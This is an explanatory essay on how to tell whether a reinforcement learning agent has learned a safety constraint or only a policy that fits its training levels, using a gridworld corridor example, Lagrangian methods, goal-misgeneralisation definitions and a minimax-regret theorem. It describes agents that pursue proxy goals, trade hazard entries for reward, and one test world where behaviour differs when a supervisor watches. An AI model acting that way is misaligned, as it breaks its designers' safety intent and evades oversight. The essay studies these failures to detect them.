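# How to tell whether a reinforcement learning agent has learned a safety constraint or only a policy that fits its training environments

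## Rewards, penalties and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. Engineers use this method to train game players, robot controllers and language models. They usually also want the agent to avoid certain states or events, called hazards, such as a lava cell in a maze or a collision on a road. An agent can avoid every hazard in training without having learned anything that would make it avoid hazards elsewhere, as a small invented example can show.

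### The corridor example

An agent has to cross a grid seven cells wide, from the left end of the middle row to a goal at the right end. The top row, two rows above, is also open, and a passage at each end connects it to the middle row. The remaining cells are walls. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the attempt, and loses 1 point for each step. One cell in the middle row, between the start and the goal, is a hazard. The agent loses 30 points for entering it, but the attempt continues. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the same three values in one of its small test worlds.

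The direct path takes six steps and runs through the hazard, so its total reward is 50 − 6 − 30 = 14. The detour goes two steps up, six across and two down, so its total reward is 50 − 10 = 40. In training the hazard is always in the middle row, so the detour is better, and any competent training method should produce an agent that takes it.

At least three different agents fit that description. The *hazard avoider* identifies the hazard cell wherever it is and takes the shortest route around it. The *route follower* has learned a fixed sequence of moves (up, along the top row and down again) that doesn't depend on where the hazard is. The *score maximizer* takes the detour because it scores 40, while the route through the hazard scores 14. It would walk through the hazard if the detour took 40 steps and scored only 10. In training, all three agents take the same ten steps and score 40.

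The usual vocabulary is easy to attach to this grid. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define as a function from states to probabilities over actions. The state here is the position of the agent together with the position of the hazard. One attempt is an episode. The reward is the number that follows a single step, and the return is the total over the episode. (Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ a little below 1. The corridor has no discounting.)

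A level is one configuration of the environment. The corridor has five training levels, one for each cell between start and goal where the hazard can be, and the training distribution gives the probability of drawing each one during training. If training never drew one of the five, that level would be new to the agent but still in the training distribution. A level with the hazard in the top row is out-of-distribution because the training distribution gives it zero probability. On that level, the hazard avoider and the price payer both walk straight along the middle row and score 44, while the route follower goes through the hazard and scores 50 − 10 − 30 = 10.

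### Penalties and early endings

The −30 in the corridor is a penalty, a negative reward for entering a hazard. A penalty is the simplest way to bring hazard avoidance into training, but its size is awkward to set. With a penalty of size $p$, the direct path yields a total reward of 44 − $p$, so the detour yields more only if $p$ is more than 4. A designer who chose 3 would get an agent that enters the hazard every time. The threshold depends on the four extra steps in this detour, not on how bad the hazard is, so a longer detour would need a larger penalty.

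Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also doesn't account for a requirement that the agent be safe during training.

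Another way is to end the episode at the hazard, so that the agent forfeits whatever it would have earned afterwards. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* that if the reward for such an ending is low enough, the best policy in the shortened problem is also the best policy under an explicit limit on hazard entries. Without that low reward, an agent may do better by entering the hazard. For example, suppose the only safe route to the goal in a larger maze takes 60 steps and brings a total reward of −10. If lava ended the episode with no further penalty, an agent that reached it in three steps would finish with −3, a higher total than the safe route brings.

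Ending the episode also limits the states the agent visits. Sun and colleagues compared the movements of a random agent in a small maze with and without endings at the lava, and identified this limited range of states as the main difficulty for existing algorithms. *CaT* ("constraints as terminations", 2024), which trains legged robots, adds that an agent whose episode always stops at a violation learns nothing about recovering from one. It instead gives each violation a probability of losing all later reward, which grows with the size of the violation. Because the check happens at every step, good behaviour elsewhere in the episode cannot average out a brief hard impact. This is one reason *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) adopts the method.

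However, if the chance of ending the episode rises with the size of the violation, the agent can again trade safety for reward, because a small violation carries only a small chance of losing future reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that the best policy will in general keep some violations wherever they gain more reward than they are expected to lose.

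### Cost limits and the Lagrangian

Penalties and endings both act through the reward. The main alternative keeps hazards out of the reward altogether. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment: its states, the available actions, the rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, a second signal that counts hazard entries, and a limit $d$. Write $J_R$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C$ for its expected total cost. The problem is then

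$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

In the corridor, this means taking the −30 out of the reward and giving the hazard a cost of 1. The direct path now has a return of 44 and a cost of 1, while the detour has a return of 40 and a cost of 0. With $d = 0$, only the detour is allowed. With $d = 0.25$, the best policy takes the direct path in a quarter of episodes, which gives an average return of 41 and an average cost exactly at the limit. Limits well above zero are normal in practice. Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which users choose the limit. They used $d = 25$ with episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot that does something unsafe in one step out of forty is within the limit.

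Most training methods do not handle the limit directly. They fold it into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase this quantity and adjusts $\lambda$ to decrease it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, give the usual update, which adds $\alpha(J_C - d)$ to $\lambda$ after each round, where $\alpha$ is a step size. So $\lambda$ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe $\lambda$ as a learned penalty coefficient.

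In the corridor, a policy that takes the direct path with probability $q$ has return $40 + 4q$ and cost $q$, so the Lagrangian is $40 + (4 - \lambda)q + \lambda d$. The best policy always enters the hazard when $\lambda$ is below 4 and never enters it when $\lambda$ is above 4. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, with $d = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 1$, and the agent adapts fully in each round. For six rounds it always enters the hazard, while $\lambda$ rises by 0.75 a round to 4.5. It then always takes the detour, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.25 a round until the hazard is worth entering again. Over a long run, the agent enters the hazard in an average of one episode in four, but hardly any single round has that rate.

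The same swings occur in full-scale training. Stooke and colleagues recorded cost and $\lambda$ oscillating throughout the training of a simulated four-legged robot, with the agent repeatedly exceeding the limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the update rule, which makes $\lambda$ a running sum of past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. Their rule, which estimates disturbances and cancels them, cut the rate of violations by up to 74% on standard benchmarks. Better control of $\lambda$ makes training safer, but it may not change what the agent has learned.

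Setting $d = 0$ rules out neither the route follower nor the price payer. The route follower meets the constraint because its cost is zero on every training level and $J_C$ averages over only those levels. In the corridor with $d = 0$ and the same step size, $\lambda$ stops rising at 4 or 5, once the detour becomes the better route. An agent that had learned to trade reward against cost at that rate would enter the hazard to avoid a 12-step detour, and would do so for less reward than an agent trained with the original penalty of 30. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets a high final $\lambda$ as a sign that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost. A low final $\lambda$ may only mean that avoiding the hazard required giving up little reward on the training levels.

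Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight constrained algorithms to train policies that manage blood sugar in simulated diabetes patients. Policies that satisfied the constraints on the training patients frequently broke safety requirements on new patients. Much of the reduction in violations came from a shield, a separate mechanism that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe.

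### Limits on the average and limits at every step

An expected cost of 0.25 per episode can mean one hazard entry in each of 25 episodes out of 100. It can also mean 99 clean episodes and one in which the agent enters the hazard 25 times. A designer who cares about the difference needs another kind of limit. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven formulations, and four of them cover most of the range, with $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$ and $\xi$ for a permitted probability:

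| Limit on | Condition | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$ | Hazard entries average at most $d$ per episode |
| Chance of any violation | $P(\text{any entry}) \le \xi$ | At most a share $\xi$ of episodes contain an entry |
| Total cost, with certainty | $P(\sum_t c_t \le d) = 1$ | No episode contains more than $d$ entries |
| Cost at every step | $P(c_t = 0) = 1$ for all $t$ | The agent never enters the hazard |

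The rows are related. The chance of at least one entry cannot exceed the expected number of entries, so a tight limit on the expected number also limits the chance. A limit on the total that must hold with certainty becomes a limit at every step if the agent tracks how much of its allowance is left and never uses more than that.

Control engineers often write the strictest version of a constraint as $h(x_t) \le 0$ at all times, where $h$ is a function that is positive exactly when the state is unsafe. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form. It comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a safety constraint, which is a requirement to avoid hazards even if entering them could be offset by reward elsewhere. However, Wachi and colleagues note that stricter limits usually mean lower reward.

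They also separate algorithms by when the limit has to hold. Those built on total cost are mostly designed to be safe once training has converged, while those built on every-step limits are typically designed to guarantee safety during training as well. In one of Leike and colleagues' test worlds, a robot that water would destroy has to cross an island. It receives its distance to the nearest water as side information and must keep that distance above zero even while it is learning.

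"With probability 1" refers only to the episodes that the policy produces in the environment as specified. In the corridor, the route follower satisfies the every-step limit with probability 1 as long as the hazard stays in the same place.

### The reward the agent sees and the performance the designer wants

Unlike in the cases so far, the behaviour that scores best is often not the behaviour the designer wants. Leike and colleagues gave each of their test worlds a reward function $R$, which the agent receives, and a performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designer wanted. They call a difference between the two a specification problem. In their boat race, the agent earns 3 points for each arrow tile it enters in the right direction, and it can collect them by moving back and forth on one tile without ever completing a lap. In another world, $R$ deducts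 30 points for taking a short cut only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, while $R^*$ deducts the 30 points every time.

Leike and colleagues call a problem a robustness problem when $R$ and $R^*$ are the same. Their lava world is the most similar to the corridor. The agent learns to reach a goal across a bridge beside a lava lake, and the test moves the bridge by one cell. They describe two policies that could pass. One senses the lava and steers around it, while the other follows a route that keeps as far as possible from where the lava was in training. The two would look alike in training. The two learning algorithms they tried, both standard in 2017, learned to collect the visible reward well but still fell short on both kinds of problem.

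What follows is mainly about robustness, where the training reward is correct but the agent may have learned the wrong thing from it. "Correct" here can only mean correct on the training levels. With the −30 penalty in the corridor, the reward ranks the two paths as the designer would on all five training levels. On a level with a 40-step detour, it ranks them the other way round, and the agent that has learned the reward exactly as given walks into the hazard.

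## What it would mean to have learned the constraint

People could reasonably disagree about whether that last agent ever learned to avoid the hazard. It entered no hazard in training, it changes its route when the hazard moves, and it crosses the hazard only when crossing scores more. The answer depends on what "learned to avoid the hazard" means, and the phrase has at least four defensible readings.

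### Four standards

The least demanding standard, called coverage here, concerns only results. An agent meets it if it enters hazards at no more than a stated rate across a stated class of levels. Whether an agent meets it can depend on the class. The corridor has 14 open cells where a hazard could be, not counting the start and the goal, with five on the direct path and nine on the detour. The route follower enters no hazard on the five training levels, but it enters the hazard on nine of the full set of 14.

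Dependence requires the agent's avoidance to respond to the hazard itself. If the hazard moves and everything else stays fixed, the agent should change its route to match. If the hazard is removed, the agent should return to the direct path.

Persistence requires the agent to keep out of the hazard even when entering would earn more reward. The agent that takes whichever route scores more fails this requirement once the detour is longer than 36 steps, because the detour then scores less than the 14 points that crossing always scores. Persistence comes in degrees. An agent that had learned a 3,000-point penalty for entering would pass every test in which crossing gains less than that, so a claim of persistence needs a stated range of extra rewards.

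Representation concerns the inside of the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. By analogy, an agent represents a constraint if it predicts whether a behaviour will lead to the hazard and rejects it for that reason. Some agents have an obvious place to look for this. PlaNet, one of the paper's examples, learns one model of how states follow each other and another of the reward, then uses both to score imagined action sequences. A single network that turns observations straight into actions may have no separate part to inspect, and Ngo and colleagues left open how far such networks plan internally.

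The table applies the standards to the three agents. The bonus in the table's fourth row is just past the hazard in the environment's middle row, where only an agent that crosses the hazard can collect it.

| Standard | Hazard avoider | Route follower | Price payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, five training levels | 0 entries | 0 entries | 0 entries |
| Coverage, all 14 levels | 0 entries | 9 entries | 0 entries |
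| Dependence: hazard moves to the top row | Takes the middle row | Walks into the hazard | Takes the middle row |
| Persistence: 100-point bonus past the hazard | Takes the detour | Takes the detour | Crosses |
| Representation | Behaviour leaves it open | None that affects the route | Behaviour leaves it open |

The route follower passes the persistence test because it ignores the bonus along with everything else. Coverage and dependence do not guarantee representation either. A lookup table with 14 stored routes, one for each hazard position, would avoid the hazard on all 14 levels and switch routes correctly whenever the hazard moved. But the table has no entry for a level with two hazards, and the agent could not work out what to do there. Conversely, an agent might represent the hazard accurately and use that representation to steer, yet still enter the hazard one time in ten because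 it controls its movements badly.

Coverage is usually the designer's ultimate goal. The other standards matter because they support predictions about levels outside the class. If an agent's route depends on the hazard, we have some reason to expect it to cope with a hazard in a new place, and much more reason than a clean record on 14 levels would give us.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

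Most research on this problem is about goals rather than constraints. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. For example, an agent that learned to fetch a coin from the end of each level still runs to the end after the coin has moved. Goal misgeneralisation is hard to define because the definition has to separate it from incompetence.

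Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do it by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. The other is that it is a "device", a policy with no objective behind it. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and let $\eta$ stand for the weight given in advance to each reward function or device. Then

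$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The term $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that policy $d$ produces trajectory $\tau$. A common choice for $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is a probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so that trajectories with more reward are more likely. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces there.

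Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities in a small grid, where each candidate reward function rewarded reaching one particular cell. They considered different ways that a policy that had solved a maze with a fixed start and goal might generalise. If the policy kept walking to the old goal position after the goal moved, its trajectories were about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. A policy that had memorised the path, and moved at random once the start position changed, had a calculated probability of about 7% of being goal-directed. The calculation correctly classified a policy that reached the goal wherever it was as goal-directed.

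The verdict depends on which candidate reward functions are considered. For example, the route follower walks through a hazard in the top row, taking ten steps to reach a goal six steps away. This route looks wasteful if every candidate rewards reaching a particular cell, but ideal if one of them rewards walking along the top row. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculations quickly become intractable in large environments.

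*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoids the mixtures and extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning. In their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and set no threshold for how quick the tuning has to be.

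Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model could have achieved the intended goal, and this can change the diagnosis. Suppose two agents follow the same route into a hazard. The first agent's network receives the hazard's position but ignores it, and a few more episodes of training might be enough to make it use the information. The second agent never receives the position, so no amount of tuning will teach it to go round the hazard, and its failure is one of capability under Shah and colleagues' definition. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not distinguish the two agents, because their trajectories are identical.

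A newer definition, from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), is stricter about competence. The agent must be optimal for the training objective on the training distributions. On the new distributions, it must be optimal for some other objective while doing very badly by the original. The paper also defines the condition that makes this possible: a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. The corridor is ambiguous between a penalty of 30 and a penalty of 3,000, since both make the ten-step detour best on all five training levels. Suppose training used 3,000 and the agent learned to act as if the penalty were 30. If the detour took 40 steps, the agent would cross and score −2,956, when it could have scored 10.

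Friedl and colleagues consider a training method that may output any agent that is optimal in training. They prove that if the training environment does not distinguish between objectives that diverge badly elsewhere, the method may output an agent that pursues the wrong one. The lemma shows that this can happen but not how often. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the lemma does not establish which ones.

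### When the thing learned is a prohibition

These definitions fit constraints less well than goals because they measure failure by the training reward. Suppose an agent trained with a hazard penalty of 30 simply weighs that penalty against the rest of its reward. Under these definitions, it does nothing wrong when it crosses the hazard to avoid a 40-step detour. The same crossing would count as goal misgeneralisation if the training penalty had been 3,000. To count it as a failure in both cases, the designer has to score hazard entries separately from reward, whatever signal the training used.

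There is also less evidence about a prohibition than about a goal, because a goal affects the agent's behavior in every episode, while a prohibition affects it only where the agent would otherwise have done the forbidden thing. For example, an agent that cannot perceive hazards and always takes the shortest path enters the hazard on five of the 14 corridor levels. It misses the hazard on the other nine only because the hazard is not on its path. Only levels where the hazard lies on a route the agent would otherwise take provide evidence about whether it has learned the constraint, and including the others in the average makes the violation rate misleadingly low.

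A prohibition can also generalise too widely. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a world where it gains a point for each apple, loses one whenever a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and test episodes lasted 200. In the test episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, so it collected fewer apples. It had learned something between "collect shields while there are monsters" and "collect shields". Counting monster attacks would not reveal this error, because it makes the agent too cautious.

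An agent can also be safe for the wrong reason. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a person who walks quietly through a cemetery because they have a sore throat. An observer might suppose that the person is following a rule of reverence, but they may never have heard of the rule. Similarly, an agent that is unable to reach a hazard has a spotless safety record, but that may change when further training or a better robot arm gives it the ability.

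Misunderstanding is harder to detect. A corridor agent might mistake hazard cells for walls. It would then go around the hazard wherever it was placed, and ignore the 100-point bonus because it treated the bonus as unreachable. This agent would meet coverage, dependence and persistence, and an internal representation would even drive its avoidance, but the representation would be of an obstacle. If the agent learned that the cell was passable, it might accept the penalty to collect the bonus.

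Shah and colleagues' definition requires that an agent that failed was capable of acting correctly. Before concluding that an agent has learned a prohibition, one also needs to know that it was capable of violating it. Their account of capability suggests testing this by rewarding a copy of the agent for entering the hazard and measuring how fast it learns to do so. If it learns at once, inability probably wasn't why the original stayed out.

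### Quaddition

Dependence and persistence are both claims about what the agent would do on levels nobody has run, and there is a well-known argument that no finite record can settle such claims. The philosopher Saul Kripke set it out in 1982 in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different operation, quaddition:

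$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits both operations, so the right answer, given what they meant before, might be 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows full access to all the facts about the person's past behaviour and mind, and demands to know which of them makes it true that the person meant addition. On the usual reading, she concludes that no such fact exists, not merely that nobody could discover it.

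The same problem arises in the corridor. Training on a grid seven cells wide is consistent with both the rule "avoid the hazard" and the rule "avoid the hazard on grids narrower than 57 cells and ignore it on wider ones". If the agent avoids the hazard on a grid 57 cells wide, that rules out the second rule, but not a similar rule with a higher threshold. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models and conclude that success on a finite set of tests, even tests outside the training distribution, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, goes further and argues that developers can discover a misaligned interpretation of a goal only after the model misbehaves.

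Barman and colleagues found something like quaddition in practice. The models they tested were almost perfect at adding numbers up to the lengths that occurred in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers tried six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range, some by a good deal, but none eliminated the collapse.

The most natural reply to the sceptic appeals to dispositions. Someone is an adder because of how they would answer addition questions, including ones nobody has asked them. Just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, an agent is a hazard avoider if it would go round the hazard on levels it will never see.

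One objection is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so large that no human brain could add them, so a person has no disposition to give their sum, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it arrived. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same object there. A person who could add the enormous numbers would need something like a brain the size of the universe, and that being's answers would be little evidence about the original person. The same problem arises for a neural network with a fixed input size. If its input is a picture of a grid up to 20 cells wide, there is no fact about what it would do on a grid 1,000 cells wide, only about what some other network would do.

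The objection from error is that dispositions include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If their dispositions determine what they mean, they are correctly performing an operation other than addition. Jared Warren proposed counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the person is clear-headed and nothing interferes. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, someone who means another operation and keeps getting it wrong could have the same dispositions. It is hard to see how a description of normal conditions could exclude this possibility without assuming that the person means addition.

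Others have looked for grounds to prefer one continuation over another. David Lewis argued that addition is a more natural operation than quaddition, which has an extra "or" in its definition, though Boghossian saw no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover mathematical functions. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) makes the preference precise for functions on lists with a symmetry: deleting an item before applying the function must give the same result as deleting it afterwards. Suppose a function swaps every list of two items, and consider whether it could leave [2, 4, 3] unchanged. Deleting the 4 from that output gives [2, 3], but deleting it from the input and then swapping gives [3, 2], so the symmetry rules this out. Checking the other two deletions in the same way leaves [3, 4, 2] as the only possible output. A sceptic can still demand a reason to believe in the symmetry.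 In the corridor, the equivalent would be to assume that widening the grid does not change how the agent treats the hazard, and that assumption is the one in doubt.

### What an engineer can settle

The sceptic's argument is about meaning, and an engineer can do without much of that. The objection from error loses most of its force, because the standard of correctness comes from the designer. If the agent enters the hazard, it has violated the constraint, whether it was trying to follow a different rule or made a mistake in following this one. (The distinction does matter for choosing a remedy.)

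Any finite set of runs is compatible with more than one rule, but this matters less once the designer states the class of levels. If the agent is deterministic and the class is the 14 corridor levels, 14 runs are enough to check whether it obeys the constraint on all of them. Rules that differ only on wider grids still fit the results, but they make no difference to a claim about those 14 levels. Allowing a second hazard in the corridor adds 91 levels, and larger classes soon become too big to run in full. The engineer then has to sample levels and estimate how often the agent obeys the constraint, with a margin of error. The estimate holds for levels drawn in the same way.

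Kripke's sceptic has only one person and one history to work with, but an engineer can copy the agent, restart it from the same state, move one cell and run it again, and so observe much of what it "would do". The engineer can also inspect the agent's network, though large networks are seldom easy to interpret. If the engineer found that no information about the hazard reaches the route follower's choice of action, this would exclude every rule under which the action varies with the hazard. There are infinitely many such rules, and behavioural tests would have to exclude them one by one.

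Answering the question also requires a list of rival explanations. Two levels, one with the hazard in the top row and one with a 40-step detour, are enough to separate the three corridor agents. But the agent that mistakes hazards for walls passes both tests, and nobody would catch it without first thinking of that possibility. A result of this kind always shows that only one of the listed explanations fits, so it can be wrong if the correct explanation is not on the list.

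*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates how little the number of tests matters. It imagines a grid with a bridge over lava, where all 1,000 evaluation layouts have visible guardrails but layouts in later use have them only half of the time. One agent avoids lava regardless of the guardrails. A second uses the guardrails to find its way. A third measures guardrail density, takes the safe path if it is above 0.9, and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava. Testing a few layouts without guardrails would distinguish the three agents, while testing a thousand more with guardrails would not.

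Santos-Grueiro also proves that if two policies agree on everything a finite evaluation can observe but differ elsewhere, no test within that evaluation can tell them apart. Since the theorem assumes such a pair exists, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem is a good reason to look for what all the tests have in common. Testing is still informative, because a test that rules out the route follower has ruled out a real and likely explanation, even if infinitely many unlikely ones remain.

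### Competent failure and ordinary failure

Another sceptic might accept all this but argue that "the agent learned the wrong goal" is only a dramatic description of a familiar problem, poor generalisation. Machine learning systems often do badly on data unlike their training data, and often rely on features that just happen to correlate with the right answer.

Goal misgeneralisation is, as Shah and colleagues say, a strict subset of generalisation failures, and Langosco and colleagues compare it to the use of unreliable features in image classifiers. The argument for giving it a separate name is that failures of capability and failures of goal differ in how much harm they do and in what fixes them.

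One agent that Shah and colleagues studied shows both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe the negative rewards. It finished with a reward far below the 0 or 1 that an agent usually gets by doing nothing or moving at random.

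Ngo and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on why the agent fails. If an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward fails because it predicts badly, a better world model will help. If its reward model is wrong, a better world model can make matters worse, because the agent will plan more effectively towards the wrong outcome. The same is true of the corridor agents. Better perception and control will help an agent that tries to avoid the hazard but sometimes enters it by accident. An agent that crosses whenever the reward outweighs the penalty will find more places to cross as its planning improves.

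Telling the two apart takes extra measurements. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports two. The first is how well the agents do on levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for the same behaviour. The second is how well they score on the proxy goal, a measure that training never used. In one of the paper's games, the agent needs keys to open chests but gains reward only for the chests. On levels where the two goals call for different behaviour, at most three chests are within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake.

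A similar measurement works for a prohibition. If an agent enters the hazard only out of clumsiness, its rate of entry should stay about the same when the designer increases the reward for crossing. If the agent instead weighs a learned penalty against the reward, its rate will jump once the gain from crossing exceeds that penalty.

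## Why a high training score does not settle the question

A training score is an average over the levels drawn during training. An agent can fail on one kind of level and still score close to the best possible average if that kind is rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, formalizes this in a theorem about goals. The argument applies to hazards almost unchanged.

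### Distinguishing levels

The theorem compares the intended goal $R$ with a proxy goal $\tilde R$, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training. Both are reward functions. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ when $R$ supplies the reward. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal there under the proxy goal is also optimal under the intended goal:

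$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal under the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

In the corridor, the route follower behaves as if its goal were to reach the far end without using the middle row. When the hazard is in the middle row, the ten-step detour is the best route under both this proxy goal and the real reward. All five original training levels are therefore non-distinguishing, and training on them cannot favor the real goal over the proxy, however long it runs. When the hazard is in the top row, the detour is still best under the proxy goal, but under the real reward it scores 10 and the straight path scores 44, so that level is C-distinguishing for every $C$ below 34.

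Some levels fit neither definition. In a level without a hazard, for example, the detour scores 40 and the straight path 44, so the route follower loses 4, which is too little to make the level C-distinguishing when $C$ is 10. The theorem assumes that neither training nor deployment contains such levels.

The paper's full term is "possibly distinguishing", because a proxy goal can have several optimal policies and only some of them may do badly. Suppose the proxy goal is to reach the far end by a route of any length. With the hazard in the middle row, the direct path and the detour satisfy this goal equally well. An agent pursuing this goal might take the detour by chance, and training would then have nothing to correct.

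### The theorem and its proof

Let $\alpha$ be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance of the training process, meaning that training delivers some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The theorem needs returns on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

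$$V^R(\pi;\text{training}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{training}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\text{deployment}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\text{deployment}) - \beta C.$$

The proof builds this policy level by level. On each distinguishing level, the policy acts optimally under the proxy goal but badly under the intended one. On every other level, it acts in any way that is optimal under the proxy goal, which by definition loses nothing under the intended goal. The policy can lose at most 1, the whole range of returns, on a distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels.

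Suppose the corridor's designer moves the hazard to the top row in 1% of training levels. The route follower scores 40 on the other 99% and 10 on that 1%, an average of 39.7. The best possible average is 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 44 = 40.04. If the hazard is in the top row in 90% of deployment levels, the route follower averages 13, and the best possible average is 43.6.

If the only choices are the direct path and the detour, returns range from 10 to 44. Subtracting 10 from each return and dividing by 34 puts the returns on the theorem's scale. On that scale, the route follower's training loss of 0.34 points is 0.01, exactly $\alpha$. Any training process that may stop at a policy whose return is 1% of the range below the optimum may therefore stop at the route follower.

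The missing 0.34 points do not show that an agent has failed to learn the constraint, because an agent that avoids the hazard everywhere but wastes two steps in 17% of episodes loses the same amount.

| Agent | Return, training | Return, deployment | Hazard entries per episode, training | Hazard entries per episode, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoider or price payer (best possible) | 40.04 | 43.6 | 0 | 0 |
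| Hazard avoider that sometimes wastes steps | 39.7 | 43.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Route follower | 39.7 | 13 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

In a larger environment, the designer seldom knows the best possible score, so they may not even know whether there is a gap between it and the agent's score. Chance can also hide the gap. A run of 100 training episodes has a 37% probability of containing no level with the hazard in the top row, and the route follower then scores a perfect 40 in every episode.

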